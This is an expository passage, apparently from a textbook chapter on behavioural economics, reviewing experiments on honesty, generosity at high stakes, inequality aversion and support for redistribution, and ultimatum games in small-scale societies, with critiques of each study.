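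People were about nine percentage points more likely to report a wallet if it contained a key, which is valuable to the owner and worthless to anyone else, so some of them clearly cared about the owner. Cohn and his colleagues attribute the rest of the effect to self-image, because survey respondents said that keeping a wallet would feel more like stealing if it held more money. Fear of getting caught seems a less likely explanation, since security cameras and the presence of colleagues made no clear difference.

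The comparison between countries is more doubtful, because the researchers counted only people who sent an email. Reporting rates were above 70 per cent in Switzerland and well below a quarter in China, and news reports treated this as a ranking of honesty. Qian Yang and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in China and went back for the wallets. Few people had sent an email, as before, but more than three quarters had kept the wallet safe for its owner. Someone at a hotel desk may reasonably expect the owner to come back for it. This criticism weakens the ranking much more than the main result, because within each country the people whose wallets contained money had the same customs about email as those whose wallets didn't. The experiment also covers only people at work whose jobs involved dealing with the public.

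To test whether people are generous with large sums, Ryan Dwyer and colleagues gave $10,000 each to 200 people in seven countries, using money from two wealthy donors (*Are People Generous When the Financial Stakes Are High?*, 2023). On average, recipients spent more than $6,400 in ways that benefited others, including almost $1,700 donated to charity. The researchers asked half the recipients to describe their spending on Twitter and the other half to keep it private, and both groups were about equally generous.

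These figures are much higher than the 20 per cent that dictators usually give, but they measure something different. Most of the money went to people the spenders had chosen, such as family and friends, and a purchase can benefit the buyer as well as others. Gifts to charity, which are closer to a dictator's gift, came to about 17 per cent. The participants were also unusual. According to Big Think, they had answered an advertisement on the social media channels of TED, which organises public talks, and had to spend everything within three months. They knew the researchers would see what they bought, and some may have wanted to pass on the donors' kindness.

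Two other sources suggest that high stakes reduce generosity without ending it. In *Hyper-altruistic behavior vanishes with high stakes* (2021), people decided what share of a lottery prize they would give to charity if they won. The share fell as the prize rose from €5 to €1,000, roughly a month's salary for people of their age, but it was still about 20 per cent at the highest amount. However, the promise cost them nothing unless they won.

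On the British television show *Golden Balls*, two contestants played a variant of the prisoner's dilemma in which each chose to split a jackpot or steal it. If only one chose to steal, that contestant took everything, and if both did, neither got anything. Van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler (2012) found that about half of the contestants chose to split, with more than $20,000 at stake on average. Contestants were especially cooperative over amounts that were large in daily life but small for the show, apparently because they judged the sums relative to the show's other jackpots. Concern for reputation may explain much of the cooperation, since friends, employers and millions of strangers could be watching.

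### Support for redistribution

Taxes and benefits affect the distribution of income far more than private gifts do. If people dislike inequality, their political views should reflect it. Thomas Epper and colleagues (2024) used choices over real money to measure how much nearly 9,000 Danes disliked having less than others and having more. They compared these measurements with the participants' views on public redistribution and with official records of their donations to charity.

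The Fehr–Schmidt model makes different predictions for charitable donations and redistributive taxes. Suppose Ann earns more than Ben and less than Cara. If she gives Ben $100, she narrows her lead over him but falls $100 further behind Cara. If the government takes $100 from Ann and $300 from Cara and gives the money to Ben, Ann comes closer to both of them. A strong dislike of being ahead (a high β) should therefore make her favour both donations and taxes, while a strong dislike of being behind (a high α) should make her favour taxes but give less to charity.

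Epper and his colleagues found that Danes who disliked having more than others were more likely to support redistribution and to donate. Those who disliked having less also supported redistribution, but donated less. This strongly supports the model, because a general tendency to be nice, or to give agreeable answers, would not lead people to support redistribution and donate less.

Switzerland regularly holds national votes on single proposals, some of them strongly redistributive. Epper, Fehr and Julien Senn found that both inequality-averse and altruistic people supported such proposals more than selfish people did. The difference was largest among the well-off, who would have had to pay. Believing that success depends on effort made people with social preferences less willing to redistribute. It did not affect selfish people's willingness, presumably because they cared less about whether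 the rich deserved their money.

Voting requires little sacrifice, however. If one vote has a chance of one in 100,000 of deciding the result, voting for a proposal that would cost her 1,000 francs costs a voter one centime on average. A rich person who votes for higher taxes may therefore be expressing an ideal that she would not pay for on her own. The Danish donations are better evidence of willingness to pay, because the donors gave up their own money.

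### Small-scale societies

Nearly all the countries in these studies have large markets, courts and schools. To find out whether people behave the same way without them, Joseph Henrich and colleagues (2001, 2005) studied 15 small-scale societies of hunter-gatherers, herders and small farmers, one of which was the Orma. Participants played the ultimatum game, usually for about a day's wages or more.

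| Society | Average offer | What responders did, and how people live |
|---|---|---|
| Machiguenga, Peru | 26% | Almost never refused; families live and work mostly on their own |
| Hadza, Tanzania | 33% | Often refused low offers; hunters share meat, but under pressure |
| Lamalera, Indonesia | 58% | Crews hunt whales together and divide them by strict rules |

Average offers in student experiments mostly lie between 40 and 50 per cent, so the range across these societies is much wider. People did not behave as self-interest predicts in any of the societies, although the Machiguenga came close in accepting whatever they were offered. Among the Au and the Gnau of Papua New Guinea, responders even turned down offers of more than half. Accepting a large gift in those societies creates an obligation, so people may refuse one for reasons unrelated to equality.

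Henrich and his colleagues found that offers were higher in societies where people bought and sold more and their livelihood depended more on cooperating with people outside the family. In the first analysis, these two features accounted for 68 per cent of the variation in offers between societies. Differences in age, sex or wealth within a society explained little.

That analysis covered only 15 societies, and the researchers ranked them partly by their own judgement. In a second round of experiments, published in 2010, they measured market exchange by the share of its food that a household bought. Again, people who bought more of their food made more equal offers. Members of a world religion, such as Christianity or Islam, also made more equal offers in some of the games. People in larger communities punished unfair offers more.

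The link with markets is fairly well established, but its cause is uncertain. Dealing with strangers every week may teach people to treat them fairly. Trade may also grow where people already treat strangers fairly, or people who are used to money may see more quickly what a game is about. Either way, the result counts against the idea that markets make people selfish.

Other researchers doubt that such differences characterize whole societies. Shakti Lamba and Ruth Mace (2011) ran a public goods game in 16 villages of one ethnic group in India, the Pahari Korwa. Contributions differed between the villages about as much as they had between entire societies, so a study of one village could have misrepresented the whole group. Armin Falk and colleagues (2018) surveyed 80,000 people in 76 countries and found that altruism and reciprocity varied much more within countries than between them.

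The games may also miss how people in small societies share. Polly Wiessner (2009) ran dictator and ultimatum games among the Ju/'hoansi of the Kalahari, who share a great deal in daily life. They were less generous to an anonymous partner, and several made sure that nobody would find out what they had done. For them, sharing takes place between particular people, who ask, remember and complain. Naar (2020), in *Gaming Anthropology*, reviewed the evidence on such experiments and found that results from one group or setting do not reliably carry over to another. Naar considers it still an open question whether people's choices in a game match their conduct in their own community.
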